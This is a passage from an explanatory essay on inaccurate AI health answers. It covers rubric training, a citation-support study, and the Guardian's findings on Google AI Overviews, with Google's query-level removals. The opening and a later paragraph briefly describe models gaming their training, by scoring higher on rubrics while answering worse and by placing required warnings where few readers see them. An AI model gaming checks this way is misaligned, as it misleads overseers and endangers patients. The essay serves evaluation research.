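The models in both studies were small, language models judged all the answers, and both teams trained mainly on rubrics that software had written. Neither result shows that training on physicians' rubrics harms the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. But each team found the damage only by using a measure that the training hadn't rewarded, and developers can lose such a measure by training on it. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on conversations from the same consensus subset that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept for testing. A developer who did this would need new questions to check the result.

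Training the model to copy good answers may be a safer use of the same data than training it to maximize the score. With copying, coverage rose to about 35 and appropriateness ended higher than it started, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

After training, developers can still check an answer against its sources. According to Search Engine Journal, Google defends AI Overviews partly by saying that they link to reputable pages, but such a link is of little use if the page doesn't support the sentence beside it.

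*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, software that splits an answer into statements, opens the cited pages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. The researchers used it to test seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their citations. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

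Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If a typical answer had five statements and each had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half were. An operator could therefore focus on a minority of answers, perhaps by having the chatbot rewrite any answer in which several statements fail the check.

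The problem persists in systems newer than GPT-4o. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a recent study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources don't support.

A support check can't show that a statement is true. "Evening primrose oil relieves eczema" would pass if the chatbot cited a supplement shop, and a correct statement with a broken link would fail. The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues partly addresses this problem by comparing claims with established medical relationships. Neither method detects when an accurate, well-sourced answer leaves out a warning the patient needs.

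### The Guardian investigation and Google's removals

Missing warnings were central to the Guardian's investigation of Google's AI Overviews, published in early January 2026. Health charities and experts reviewed the summaries. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* lists two of the errors. One summary gave people with pancreatic cancer dietary advice that could lead to malnutrition. Another presented ranges for liver function tests as if they applied to everyone, although normal values vary between patients. The British Liver Trust pointed out that the numbers appeared in bold, with no warning that someone with normal results can still have serious liver disease.

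Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* adds that a summary wrongly listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Mind, a mental health charity, said some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice". The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries that drew on different sources.

Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. An incomplete screenshot could leave out a caveat further down, but a caveat that readers have to expand or scroll to find may not help them much.

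About nine days later, the Guardian reported that Google had stopped showing overviews for two searches, one asking for the normal range for liver blood tests and the other for liver function tests. iAfrica reports that "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for the same tests, still produced a summary when the Guardian tried it. Some hours after the article appeared, it no longer did, but Google still offered to run the query in AI Mode. Google may have blocked a few more phrases or started to recognise the question itself, but it didn't explain which. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss individual removals but said Google acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

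After Google removed the overviews for liver ranges, Gizmodo found that people who searched for those ranges saw snippets, short excerpts from ordinary search results, at the top of the page instead. If Google is right that overviews and snippets are equally accurate, replacing one with the other wouldn't make the average answer more accurate. It might still help with liver tests if the snippet came from a page that explains how ranges vary, but a snippet can cut off that explanation too.

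Google has kept AI Overviews and expanded its business around them. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) put their audience at more than 2 billion people a month in August. In October, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google now allows ads for certain pharmaceutical products in AI Overviews and AI Mode. In June, a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that the company is contesting the decision. Liability gives Google a reason to prevent errors before anyone reports them, which it can't do by removing AI Overviews from individual queries.

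### From single queries to kinds of question

People can ask for a liver test range in 80 ways by combining four openings ("what is the", "what's a", "my", or nothing), five names for the tests and four phrases such as "normal range" or "reference range", not counting spelling mistakes or other languages. Blocking two of these queries covers 2.5% of them. Kidney, thyroid and hormone tests would each need their own list.

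Blocking answers to specific queries is harder with chatbots because people write whole paragraphs to them. Someone might paste in a page of test results, mention that they are pregnant and ask whether anything looks wrong. No one else will type exactly that message, so there is no fixed query to block.

Errors are also easy to miss when answers change from one run to the next. If a dangerous summary appears in one of every five runs of a query, a single check will miss it 80% of the time. Ten checks would catch it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company that retests a reported query once and sees a good answer can't conclude that it has fixed the problem.

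A general fix would have to recognise the kind of question however it is worded. For blood tests, the software would need to detect that the answer depends on the patient. It would then need a standard for an adequate answer. A good answer might refer readers to the range on their own laboratory report and warn them that a normal result doesn't rule out disease. A chatbot could also ask for the person's age, sex and reason for the test. Refusing every question about blood tests would be easier, but it would block useful answers, such as whether to fast beforehand.

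Developers could test the fix on hundreds of reworded questions, asking each several times and including some that should still get a normal answer. A HealthBench-style rubric would work for this if any answer that missed the key warning failed outright. Developers would also need to keep some questions out of training, since a model can learn to add the required warning where few readers will see it.

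They would still have to find out which kinds of question get bad answers. In this case, journalists and charities did that work, starting with conditions the charities know well. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the company, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. A chatbot's answer may appear once, to one person, who has no reason to suspect that it is wrong, whereas a bad web page stays at its address, where anyone can find and criticise it.
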